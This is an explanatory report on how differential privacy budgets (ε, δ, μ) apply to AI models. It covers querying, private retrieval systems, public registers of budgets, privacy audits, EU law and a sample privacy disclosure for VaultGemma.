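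Google's disclosure is better on the first two counts, but an Apple user is closer to calculating a personal total. Apple lets people view the reports their device sends, and the files that Tang and colleagues examined included the ε of each record. A user could add these up but would have to keep copies, because iPhones deleted the files after seven days and Macs after about a month.

A Gboard user can add up the published budgets for one language, but the total is only an upper limit on their privacy loss. The actual loss can be much lower because it depends on which training runs their phone joined, and neither Xu's team nor Daly's describes a way for the user to find out which ones those were. When Google trained a Japanese model on the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point but only 8.5 million contributed, so that run caused no privacy loss for users of the other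 27 million.

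## What happens to the budget when people query a model

The Census Bureau published a fixed set of tables, but people can keep asking an AI model new questions for as long as it is available. If each answer revealed more about the training data, any ε published with the model would soon understate the privacy loss. Whether this happens depends on where the developer adds the noise and whether the system also uses private data outside the training set.

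| Design | Where the noise is | Effect of a query on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Privately trained model | In the training | None |
| Ordinary models behind a private service | In each answer | Uses part of the budget |
| Model given new data after training | Nowhere, unless the developer adds it | The training ε does not cover the new data |

### Models trained with noise

Google added VaultGemma's noise during training, so every answer from the model is post-processing and leaves ε at 2. Downloading the weights doesn't change ε either. Similarly, the Census Bureau added its noise once, and people have queried the resulting file ever since without further privacy loss.

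Repeating a question can average out the noise only if each answer contains new noise. The employer in the insurance example could do this because the insurer added new noise to every answer. A trained model's noise is fixed in its weights, so someone who asks it the same question a thousand times learns more about the weights but gets no closer to what they would be without the noise.

Repeated attempts can still extract more text, as Diwan and colleagues found with VaultGemma. Suppose a random ten-digit phone number occurs in only one training sequence. Without the model, someone who makes a million different guesses has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right number. With a million attempts at extracting it from VaultGemma, the chance is at most e² times as high, plus δ, or about 1 in 1,350 in total. For a single attempt, the limit is 1 in 1.2 billion. The chance of getting the number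 rises with more attempts, both with and without the model, and ε limits only the ratio between the two chances. A developer can therefore make extraction harder in practice by restricting the number of queries, although ε stays the same.

### Services that add noise to each answer

A company that keeps its model on a server and shows customers only the answers can protect those answers instead of making the model itself private. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) studied this approach, called private prediction. The paper's definition applies the usual inequality to the whole exchange between customer and service, even if the customer chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

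For some tasks, such as learning a cut-off on a numerical scale, private prediction needs far less data than private training. When δ is zero, training a private model takes more examples as the scale becomes finer, but making a single private prediction does not.

The best-known system of this kind is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. It produces an answer as follows:

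1. The developer divides the private data into parts that do not overlap and trains an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each part.
2. Every teacher votes for an answer to the question.
3. The software adds Laplace noise to the vote counts and returns the answer with the highest noisy count.

Jessie's record is in only one part, so it can change only one teacher's vote. If the noise has a scale of 20 votes, each answer has an ε of 0.1.

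The next answer needs fresh noise, which uses more of the budget. Simple addition gives 1,000 answers a total ε of 100. Accounting in ρ gives a much lower figure. An answer with an ε of 0.1 has a ρ of at most 0.1²/2 = 0.005, so 1,000 answers have a ρ of 5. At a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, Bun and Steinke's formula converts this to

ε = 5 + 2√(5 × 23.03) ≈ 26.5

The last column below treats the combined privacy loss as Gaussian, which is a good approximation for many small losses.

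| Answers at ε = 0.1 | ε by simple addition | ε by ρ accounting | Attacker's hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7.3 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 26.5 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 118 | Over 99.9% |

Papernot and colleagues work through the same case of 1,000 answers and get an ε of about 26 at a δ of 10⁻⁶. Their formula is looser than Bun and Steinke's, which gives 21.6 at the same δ, so the similarity to 26.5 is a coincidence.

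A service that wanted to keep its total ε at 10, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰, would have to stop after about 180 answers. Language models use up a budget even faster because they predict one token at a time. If each token used an ε of 0.1, the row for 1,000 answers would cover a single reply of about 750 words. In *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models* (2022), an early attempt to protect each token, ε grew in proportion to the number of predictions, and the model was unusable at a total ε of 50 or less.

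### When the budget runs out

When its budget runs out, a service's simplest option is to stop answering. Customers could pool their answers, so the limit has to apply to all of them together. This means one heavy user can use up the budget for everyone. A service could start a new budget each month, much as Apple's devices renew their allowance each day, but its published ε would then cover only one month.

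A service could also plan for more questions by adding more noise to each answer. To give a million answers with the same total ρ of 5, PATE would need noise with a scale of about 630 votes instead of 20. That much noise would obscure the result of the vote unless there were thousands of teachers.

PMixED, a system for language models, relies more heavily on a public model when the privacy budget per token is small. It trains several models on separate parts of the private data, moves their predictions towards those of the public model, and averages the results. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) tested it on Wikipedia text at a total ε of about 1. The public model predicted the next token correctly 24.4% of the time, and PMixED without privacy protection did so 27.9% of the time. When the budget had to cover 100 tokens, PMixED scored 26.4%,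 which is 56% of the possible gain over the public model. When the budget had to cover a million tokens, it scored 24.5%, so the private data barely improved its predictions.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's own method kept 98% of its gain at every length they tested, but it offers a different kind of guarantee. They trained 128 versions of a model, each on about half of the private records, and randomly chose one as the real version. The service adds noise to that version's choice of token only when the versions disagree, and they all agreed about 83% of the time. The guarantee limits how well an attacker can identify the real version. It provides no ε to publish, and it assumes a particular random choice of version, whereas differential privacy covers the worst case.

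One of their tests shows why the difference matters. They planted a phrase and made every version trained on it complete the phrase with a secret token. With enough noise, the attacker could not tell whether the real version had trained on the phrase, yet the service produced the secret token about half the time whether or not it had. Half the versions had trained on the phrase, so the token was always among the candidates. Differential privacy with a small ε and δ would not allow this for a hard-to-guess secret in a single record, because it limits how much one record can change the probability of any output.

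Another option is to use the whole budget to train a model that people can then query without limit. Papernot and colleagues had the teachers label a limited number of public examples, trained a new "student" model on the labels, and released only the student. Queries to the student are post-processing. On photographs of house numbers, the student was right 90.7% of the time, with an ε of 8.19 at a δ of 10⁻⁶. The simple formula had given an ε of about 26 for these settings, but a more careful analysis counts less privacy loss when the teachers agree so strongly that one vote could hardly change the result.

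That saving complicates publication because the lower ε depends on how the teachers voted, and so on the private data. Publishing its exact value would release more information about that data. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) describes a way to reduce the privacy loss itself. The software answers the student only when the teachers agree and the student is unsure, so it doesn't use up budget on labels the student wouldn't learn from.

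Synthetic text works on the same principle. A private prediction system can use its budget to write artificial documents one token at a time, and people can then search the documents or train on them without using any more of it. According to the practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), researchers often take this approach when they need to answer many statistical queries. The Bureau did something similar when it turned noisy measurements into a list of artificial person records.

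*Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) proves that a service that privately answers unlimited questions using only its original training data needs at least as much data as private training does. Intuitively, anyone could ask it enough questions to build a copy of the model, and the copy would be private too. The paper's own system avoids this requirement by also learning from customers' questions, so it has to protect the privacy of those questions as well.

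Private training can become the better choice after only a few queries. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten, 2020) compared the approaches on recognising handwritten digits at an ε of 1. With δ at zero, voting among separately trained models was most accurate for small numbers of predictions, but a private training method overtook it at about 80. With a δ of 10⁻⁵, two private training methods did at least as well as voting for any number of predictions. The models were small and simple, so the figure of 80 may not apply to language models.

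### Documents, prompts and memories

Many AI systems also use private data that they receive after training. A hospital's assistant may search patient records, a chatbot may store notes about its users, and a user may paste a private letter into a prompt. The ε for training does not cover any of this data. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a model that changes the style of a picture. The output still shows what was in the picture, no matter how privately the developer trained the model.

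When an assistant stores memories, privacy also depends on context. Suppose Jessie tells an assistant about her illness, and it later mentions the illness in a message it drafts to her employer. Cyffers discusses contextual integrity, a framework that judges a flow of information by the sender, the subject, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Mentioning the illness may be appropriate in a message to Jessie's doctor but a violation in one to her employer, and ε does not reflect that difference.

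Fine-tuning a model on its users' conversations is a new training run with its own privacy loss. This adds to any earlier loss for the same users, as with Gboard's successive models.

Retrieval-augmented generation systems search a collection of documents and put the most relevant ones into the model's prompt. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) compares five private systems of this kind and finds that the same ε can mean very different things. The table shows what an ε of 10 means for three of them.

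| System | What the budget covers | Limit on total ε after 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPSparseVoteRAG | One answer | 1,000 |
| MURAG | Each document, over all questions | 10 |
| DP-SynRAG | The whole collection, once | 10 |

Better accounting barely lowers the first figure. In the PATE example, accounting in ρ reduced the total from 100 to 26.5, but this works only when the loss per answer is small. Zhang calculates that at an ε of 10 per answer, even the best possible general method would lower the total of 1,000 by less than 0.0001.

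DPSparseVoteRAG divides the retrieved documents into groups and has the model predict the next token once for each group. It uses the privacy budget only when the groups do not support the token the model would have written without any documents. It still mostly needs an ε of at least 10 per answer to do better than a model with no documents. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) introduces a newer system, DP-KSA, which privately picks a few keywords from draft answers and gives the model only those. According to Zhang, it starts to help at an ε of about 2 per answer.

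*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MURAG, a system designed to answer many questions. MURAG gives every document its own budget, which it draws on only when it selects that document for a question. When a document's budget runs out, MURAG stops using that document and continues with the rest. Wu and colleagues report useful answers to hundreds of questions at a total ε of about 10, whereas budgeting for each answer separately might require an ε as high as 1,000.

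These results depend on the questions being largely unrelated. Two of the tests used 100 unrelated general-knowledge questions and about 20 million Wikipedia documents, most of which were relevant to at most one or two questions. In the main experiments, each document's budget was enough for one use. Zhang, who also worked on MURAG, calculates that at this setting a document relevant to 1% of questions has a 50% chance of having used up its budget after about 70 questions. A document relevant to a quarter of questions reaches that point in fewer than three. If a clinic's staff kept asking about the same patients, the system would soon be unable to use those patients' records.

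DP-SynRAG avoids this by writing an artificial version of the collection once. *ScoreShield* (2026) points out that this allows unlimited retrieval, but any detail missing from the artificial text is unavailable for every later question. The reported δ of 10⁻³ is also very large. In the worst case, it allows about ten documents in a collection of 10,000 to be exposed completely.

Developers can protect the examples in a prompt by privately generating artificial ones to use instead, as Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani describe. Systems that use real examples can reduce their privacy loss by choosing them at random, as VaultGemma's training did with its batches. Retrieval can't directly benefit from random selection because it has to find the most relevant documents. When Wu and colleagues searched a random sample of the collection for each question, the sample usually missed the few documents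 that mattered, and the system did worse than one with no documents.

Private retrieval also conflicts with showing sources. If a system displays a patient's record, it reveals with certainty that the record is in the collection. Zhang shows that differential privacy allows this with a probability of at most δ, whatever ε is. A system with a meaningful guarantee therefore can't routinely quote its documents word for word, although checking sources is one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

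All five systems use a document as the privacy unit, so a patient with twenty records could have an ε of 200 if each document has an ε of 10. Real attacks have been far less successful than such budgets allow. In tests of two of the systems at an ε of 10, membership attacks scored between 0.45 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 without protection. The guarantee would have allowed a score of 0.99995. The only reason Zhang found in the papers for choosing an ε of 10 is that the methods become useful at roughly that level, so the need for accuracy seems to have set the budget, as with the census.

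### Fixed tables and open-ended uses

People can query a privately trained model any number of times without changing ε, just as they can with a published census file. But a developer can't easily report how much accuracy was lost, as the Bureau did, because the Bureau knew in advance which tables it would publish. It could give some tables a larger share of the budget, calculate the noise in each query, and report typical errors for counties, towns and blocks.

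A general-purpose model has no such list, because people use the same model to translate letters, write software and ask about medicines. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, and no parameter serves only one use, so a developer can't simply reserve part of the budget for medical questions. Anyone can calculate the noise in a census tract's count by race, but there is no comparable figure for a model's answer about malaria.

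A developer might reply that benchmarks can do this. It could test the model on each important use, with and without privacy protection, and publish the differences. This works well for a narrow product such as Gboard, which Google could test by measuring typing speed and corrections. For broader models, benchmarks can at least show which abilities suffer most. VaultGemma, for example, scored low on general knowledge.

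But benchmarks cover only the uses that someone thought to test. The Bureau had this problem too, with elementary school districts and voting precincts. Outsiders could still measure the errors there by adding up the published counts for the blocks in each area and comparing the totals with the 2010 tables. Benchmark scores can't be combined this way, so nobody can work out how accurate a model's tax advice is from its scores in arithmetic and reading.

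Average scores can also hide losses for a few people. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* explains that private training makes it harder to learn from patients with uncommon conditions. A medical benchmark of mostly common illnesses could show almost no loss even if the model had become useless for a rare one. Separate tests for rare conditions would reveal this, but the developer would have to know which conditions to test.

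### Inferences about people outside the data

Also, ε does not limit what a model can infer about people outside its training data, just as it does not stop an insurer from applying the results of a smoking study to smokers who were not in it. Analysts can make such inferences from census tables too, but they have to find the right tables, link them to names and choose a statistical method. A chatbot user can simply paste in Jessie's posts and ask whether she is likely to be ill. The answer would combine medical patterns learned from other people with the text in the prompt, and the training ε limits neither. A smaller ε would prevent the inference only if it left the model with too little medical knowledge to make it.

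## What a model's published budget should state, and who could check it

Google published more about VaultGemma's training than most developers do, but readers could still misunderstand its guarantee. According to The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI*, nobody could in theory reconstruct a confidential document from the model, even if Google had trained it on that document. This is roughly right for a short document that appears once, but not for text that appears in many copies, because the ε of 2 covers one sequence at a time.

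An ε therefore needs to be published with other facts. On a personal site, Dreben lists four: the privacy unit, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the accounting method and the parts of training that the guarantee covers. Researchers have proposed longer lists since 2019, and some of these researchers now run a public register.

### A register of budgets

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, interviewed people who had put differential privacy into use and found no agreement on how to choose ε. They proposed an "Epsilon Registry", in which every organisation using the method would state seven things about each dataset:

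1. the paths by which one person's data can affect what other people see;
2. the privacy unit;
3. the ε for each unit on each path;
4. the "burn rate", or how much privacy each person loses over time;
5. the total loss at which the organisation stops using the data;
6. the variant of differential privacy;
7. the reasons for all these choices.

Apple's and Gboard's disclosures fall short on the fourth and fifth items, since neither Apple nor Google has published a lifetime limit. VaultGemma's falls short on the seventh, the reasons. Dwork and colleagues considered the reasons essential and compared the first six items without them to an advertisement.

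They doubted that companies would volunteer any of this. A company may think that describing its defences helps attackers, or that customers could not understand the details. It would also have to keep the description up to date, and could face legal action if its software did not match it. They therefore wanted a "right to know" law that would let customers, researchers and regulators see companies' choices. Compliance would be easy, because a company already knows its ε and can publish it without weakening anyone's privacy.

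No such law followed, but volunteers began collecting the figures. Damien Desfontaines has kept *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* since 2021. Its main part includes only projects that have published both their parameters and their privacy unit. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues. The guidelines arrange the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the privacy unit at the top, the algorithm and its implementation in the middle, and security and data collection at the base. Each layer depends on those below it, so a small ε gives little protection if anyone can copy the original records.

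*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) presents a standard "deployment card" based on these guidelines and the 2019 proposal, with cards for 21 real systems filled in from public documents. A live register run by OpenDP, an open-source project based at Harvard, uses much of this design. The register held over 30 entries in December 2025, according to *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025).

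The live register has three levels of disclosure, which OpenDP's *Transparency Tiers* describes:

| Tier | What an entry must contain |
|---|---|
| 1 | Who released what, when and for what use |
| 2 | Also the variant, the privacy unit, ε or its equivalent, and where the noise is added |
| 3 | Also exact counts and other unprotected figures, the accounting, the implementation and the reasons for the choices |

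A company can therefore appear in a register inspired by the call to "expose your epsilons" without giving an ε. The easy first tier may attract more entries, but readers need to know that inclusion is not a sign of quality. According to NIST's slides for *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), the editors check entries only for completeness, not quality.

NIST proposed in September 2025 to host the register itself. In February 2026 it planned to launch its version around August, but Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* describes the final decision as pending. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, banned noise in June, but the ban does not prevent NIST from hosting a register of other organisations' noise.

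Altman and colleagues have drafted a proposal for a voluntary register. They hope it will let regulators compare a new system with similar ones and ask why it lacks a protection that others have. They warn that engineers already treat the few known budgets as benchmarks. A voluntary register could make this worse, because companies with embarrassing budgets can choose not to join.

Nanayakkara and colleagues watched 16 practitioners use their prototype. Most looked at ε together with the privacy unit, and some considered whether the data product was worth having. Several wanted to judge accuracy too, but few cards contained any measure of it, so they guessed from the size of the population. One participant found budgets hard to judge because some values of ε would give "garbage utility" compared to others. The participants also expected organisations to hesitate to publish their choices because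 of the work and risk involved. Nearly all of them had doctorates, and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts, so the study is weak evidence of how anyone else would use a register.

### Reporting μ instead of ε

A register's entries also have to be comparable. Gomez and colleagues argue that ε is unsuitable for comparing AI models, because developers usually set δ according to the size of the dataset, and values of ε at different δ cannot be compared. With Gaussian noise, an ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a μ of 1.26, while an ε of 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a μ of 1.31. A lower μ means stronger privacy, so the first guarantee is slightly stronger even though its ε is a third larger.

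A single pair of ε and δ can also greatly understate a model's protection. Gomez and colleagues examined an image classifier trained with DP-SGD for 2,000 steps, with an ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If an attacker accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%, exact accounting limits the hit rate to 61%. They calculated that someone who knew only ε and δ would have to allow for a hit rate of 99.95%.

They propose that developers calculate a μ as follows:

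1. Use accounting software to find the exact trade-off between false alarms and hits.
2. Find the smallest μ that never overstates the protection at any false-alarm rate.
3. Measure the remaining gap between the two curves, which they call regret.

If the regret is below 0.01, μ overstates the attacker's best advantage (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) by at most 2 percentage points. For the image classifier, μ is 1.57, with a regret of about 0.001, compared with 0.217 for the pair. The calculation takes seconds. For the census budget allocation of August 2022, Gomez and colleagues found a μ of 2.70 on a laptop, while an earlier team's software took over nine hours on 96 processors.

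Cyffers defended ε in November 2025, arguing that developers should use the tightest accounting they can but convert the result to ε and δ so that everyone reports on one familiar scale. A loose conversion does little harm, in this view, because only the order of magnitude matters. No single number can rank every procedure anyway, since one may be more private at low false-alarm rates and another at high ones.

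The stronger part of the argument is that people who compare budgets too closely will start to game them. A developer can report a smaller ε by changing what it covers. For example, the ε for a system that predicts which advertisements people click might cover the clicks but leave out everything else the company knows about each user. In federated learning with 10,000 phones, the same noise can give an ε about 100 times as large against the server as against people who see only the finished model. Reporting μ instead of ε would fix neither problem.

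Cyffers is right that the unit and the coverage matter more than the choice of scale. But a reader who knows only the order of magnitude of ε can't tell whether an attacker's hit rate is limited to 61% or 99.95%. Gomez and colleagues prove that for any ε and any δ above zero, some procedure satisfies the pair but has no finite μ, so the reader can't recover μ from a published pair either. The sensible solution is to publish the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of steps, from which anyone can calculate the budget on either scale.

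μ is also a poor fit for some systems. Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, gives two examples. One is randomised response, the coin-tossing method that Apple's device reports resemble. The other is choosing the option with the most votes after adding noise, as PATE does.

VaultGemma seems to be another awkward case. Gomez and colleagues found that μ fits well when the noise is at least twice the clipping limit and there are at least 400 steps. VaultGemma had plenty of steps, but its noise was only 0.614 times the limit. The standard approximation for a long training run is

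μ ≈ q √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

where q is the chance that a sequence enters a batch, T is the number of steps and σ is the noise relative to the clipping limit. With q = 1/24,500, T = 100,000 and σ = 0.614, this gives a μ of about 0.05. But an ordinary Gaussian procedure with VaultGemma's ε and δ would have a μ of about 0.33.

The two estimates differ because they describe different parts of the privacy loss. Training usually reveals almost nothing about a given sequence, but very rarely a single step reveals much more, and at a δ as small as 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ these rare steps determine ε. The approximation largely leaves them out, so it understates the privacy loss too much to be published as a guarantee. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a μ of 0.05 allows a hit rate of 1.1% and a μ of 0.33 allows 2.3%, while the published pair allows 7.4%. For a model like this, the developer should publish the whole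 curve, as Gomez and colleagues recommend when μ fits badly.

### Choosing ε from tolerable odds

Neither scale helps a developer decide how much privacy loss to accept. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, start from that decision. Their method compares an attacker's odds of learning something about Jessie when she is in the data with the odds when she isn't. The agency decides how far the release may increase this ratio. If the largest tolerable factor is B, then

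ε = ½ ln B

The half appears because their ε covers adding or removing one record, while changing what Jessie's record says counts as doing both.

The tolerable factor can depend on what the attacker already believes. Pathiraja and Reiter use a genetic study of 1,095 people, about half of whom have Crohn's disease, compared with 0.125% of the population. Before seeing any results, an attacker who knows this puts a participant's odds of having the disease at about 800 times a non-participant's. In their example, the agency lets the release multiply this ratio by up to 5, which gives an ε of 0.805. For an attacker who thinks participation is unrelated to health, the agency allows only a doubling, which gives 0.347. It uses the smaller value to cover both attackers.

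The agency could explain this choice to participants in one sentence, which the Census Bureau could not do for its ε of 19.61. But someone still has to decide that doubling is acceptable, and the method does not account for accuracy. For a count of the study's patients, an ε of 0.347 adds an average error of only about three people in 550. By contrast, the language model VaultGemma lost a good deal of capability at an ε of 2. That looser budget would let the ratio grow by a factor of 55 even with δ at zero.

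The method also requires δ to be zero, which rules out DP-SGD. Pathiraja and Reiter leave other definitions to future work. They also assume that Jessie's record would not change the attacker's beliefs about anyone else, which would be hard to defend for posts in which people write about each other.

Kazan and colleagues show how to make a similar statement when δ is above zero. In their example, a company asks employees whether they feel supported by their manager and gives the manager noisy totals, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that one employee answered no. After seeing the totals, there is at least a 99% probability that the manager will still put that chance between 48% and 52%.

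### What people understand

Explanations of this kind seem to work better than general assurances. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people for *"I need a better description"* (2021). Respondents cared about the leaks that differential privacy limits and were more willing to share data when such leaks were less likely. But the descriptions then used by companies and the press gave them varying and sometimes false expectations. For example, people may expect protection from the company itself when the company adds noise only to what outsiders see.

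In *What Are the Chances?* (2023), Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues tested three explanations of ε on 963 people. Two gave the risk as odds, one in words and one with a picture, showing how many of 100 possible results would lead someone to believe a certain thing about the respondent, with and without the respondent's data. The third showed examples of noisy results. People understood the risk better from the odds than from the examples or a standard description that left out ε. People given information about ε were also more willing to share their data than those given the standard description, but their willingness fell as the protection weakened.

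This is good evidence that non-experts can use a budget if someone translates it for them. But both surveys were about people deciding whether to hand over their own data. Most people whose words are in VaultGemma's training data never had that choice, and they don't know how many sequences contain their text. So a correct statement of the odds for one sequence would not tell Jessie her own risk.

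### How a privacy audit works

An explanation helps only if the number is true. A proof can be correct while the software that is supposed to follow it contains a mistake, so researchers test the software by attacking it. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, describe the usual method:

1. The auditor creates an unusual record, called a canary.
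2. The auditor trains many models with the canary in the data and many without it.
3. A membership inference attack guesses, for each model, whether the canary was there. It might check how well the model predicts the canary's text.
4. The auditor counts hits and false alarms, allows for chance, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the result.

The last step reverses the limit on an attacker's hit rate:

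ε ≥ ln((hit rate − δ) / false-alarm rate)

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack produces 300 hits and 20 false alarms. The ratio of hits to false alarms is 15, and its natural logarithm is 2.7. After allowing for chance at 95% confidence, the auditor can conclude that ε is at least about 2.2. This refutes a claim that ε is 2. It is consistent with a claim of 5 but does not confirm it, since a better attack might have shown that ε is higher.

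The number of models also limits how large a privacy loss an audit can prove, so small budgets are much easier to refute than large ones. Even if the attack were right about all 2,000 models, the auditor could conclude only that ε is at least 5.6, because the true false-alarm rate might be as high as 0.37%. Proving a loss as large as the Census Bureau's 19.61 this way would take over a billion runs on each side.

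Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) refuted a stated privacy budget in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. They audited open-source code for a new private training method whose developers claimed an ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a model that recognises handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 small models on each of two datasets that differed in one record and found, with more than 99.99999999% confidence, that ε was at least 2.79. A scaling mistake in the code had made the noise too small.

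Such mistakes are not unusual. Annamalai and colleagues describe a popular technique for answering a series of yes-or-no questions privately. Most implementations of it turned out not to be differentially private. They also reviewed 45 papers on auditing and judged each method on whether it needs only one or two runs, works on unmodified software, and finds a privacy loss close to the true one. Some audits meet all three criteria for simple procedures, but none does for DP-SGD.

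Auditors can get close to the true privacy loss in two training runs if they are allowed to insert their own gradients at every step and see every intermediate model. But this means testing modified software, so they might miss a mistake elsewhere, such as in the code that loads the data. Getting close with unmodified software takes a great many runs. Single-run audits plant many canaries at once, but their estimates fall well below the true loss. Annamalai and colleagues point out that an audit is of little use for finding mistakes if it passes software that leaks twice its limit.

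Training a language model even a few hundred times takes too much compute, so auditors have to rely on the weaker single-run methods. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced better canaries for these audits. On one ordinary fine-tuned model, they raised the hit rate at 1% false alarms from 4.2% to 49.6%. On a model trained with an ε of 4, the audit showed that ε was at least about 1, whereas previous audits under the same realistic conditions had shown almost nothing. An audit with that much slack would probably miss a mistake that doubled VaultGemma's ε from 2 to 4. It can detect missing noise, or noise that is far too small, but it can't confirm a budget's precise value.

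### What an outsider would need

An outsider can check different parts of the claim depending on what the developer provides:

| What the outsider has | What the outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level, sampling rate and steps | Whether they give the published ε | Whether the developer used them |
| The finished model | Whether it repeats known text | Which text it trained on, and how often |
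| Training code | Whether it clips and adds noise correctly | Whether this code produced the model |
| Data pipeline | How often documents repeat, and what one unit contains | Whether the developer used this data |
| Random seeds and saved models | Whether selected steps really happened as described | Steps that nobody checks |

For the census, outsiders had the code and the budget certificates, which is how Terada's team found that the stated privacy budget of 19.61 should have been 17.44. For VaultGemma, outsiders have the settings and the model but not the training data. They don't know which sequences were in that data, so they can't run a proper audit even with the best attack.

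Publishing the random seeds would make the calculation reproducible but would destroy the guarantee, because anyone who knew the seeds could regenerate the noise and remove its effect. Only an auditor who can keep the seeds secret should have them. The auditor could choose 100 of VaultGemma's 100,000 steps at random and repeat them from saved copies of the model, using about 0.1% of the computation that training took. If the developer had left out the noise in 5% of the steps, the auditor would catch this with a probability of 99.4%. But the auditor would miss a single step without noise 99.9% of the time, and one such step could be enough to expose a sequence.

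The auditor would have to be involved before training started. Canaries have to be in the data from the beginning, and the developer has to save the intermediate models and record a digital fingerprint of each so that it can't change them later. Adding a few thousand canaries to 12.7 billion sequences would hardly affect the model.

Gboard's new training system replaces some of this trust with protected hardware and a public log, which would prevent a developer from publishing one program and running another. People would still have to read and test the published code to find mistakes in it.

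### What European law requires

*Opinion 28/2024* from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. EU data protection law does not apply to an anonymous model itself. The Board considers a model anonymous only if, for everyone in the training data, the probability that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the probability that queries could produce it, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

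The Board lists differential privacy among the techniques that can support a claim of anonymity, along with tests against membership inference and other attacks. It doesn't set a maximum ε, and ε alone could not satisfy its test, because the test concerns the absolute chance of getting someone's data out of the model, while ε limits how much one unit of training data changes that chance. If a random phone number appears in one VaultGemma training sequence, the chance of extracting it with a single guess is at most 1 in 1.2 billion, which a regulator might well call insignificant. The limit rises to 1 in 7,000 if the phone number appears in seven sequences. A regulator would therefore need to know both the budget and how many sequences contain the data.

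The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which regulators can request. It must cover the model's design, its training process, and the origin and selection of its training data. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. Neither requirement mentions a privacy budget. A developer that uses differential privacy could include its budget in the documentation, but that would not make the budget public.

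### A sample disclosure for VaultGemma

The disclosure below follows proposals by Dwork and colleagues and by Nanayakkara and colleagues, and adds rows for accuracy and audits. Google has published most of the facts in it, but not in one place.

The fifth item in the 2019 proposal was a limit on the total privacy loss from all uses of the data. Google had already released Gemma 2 models trained on the same data without noise, which reproduced some of their training text. The combined loss of these releases therefore has no finite limit. VaultGemma's ε covers only the loss that VaultGemma adds, and someone whose text is in the data may already have lost more privacy through Gemma 2.

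| Item | VaultGemma 1B, released September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Privacy unit | One sequence of 1,024 tokens (about 750 words), compared with a blank. Not a person or a document |
| Budget | ε = 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for the whole training run |
| μ | Not published. Rough estimates range from 0.05 to 0.33, and neither is a guarantee. The full curve would be better |
| Settings | Noise of 0.614 times the clipping limit, batches of about 518,000 sequences, 100,000 steps |
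| What this means | If a text is in only one sequence, an attacker with 1% false alarms can detect it at most 7.4% of the time |
| Repeated text | Some documents appear up to seven times, which raises ε to 14. With thirteen or more copies there is no formal limit |
| Data covered | 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles |
| Data not covered | The vocabulary, and anything that users or developers add later through prompts, searches or fine-tuning |
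| Effect of queries | None on ε, however many people ask |
| Other releases from the same data | Gemma 2 models, trained without noise. No limit on the combined loss |
| Accuracy cost | General knowledge 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. No otherwise identical model without noise exists for comparison |
| Reason for choosing ε = 2 | Not given |
| Audit of ε | No lower limit published |
| Memorisation tests | Google: none of about a million sampled passages reproduced. Outside researchers: 7.6% of 14,460 passages that are common on the web, though they could not confirm that these were in the training data |
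| What outsiders can check | The calculation of ε from the settings, but not the data or the training run |
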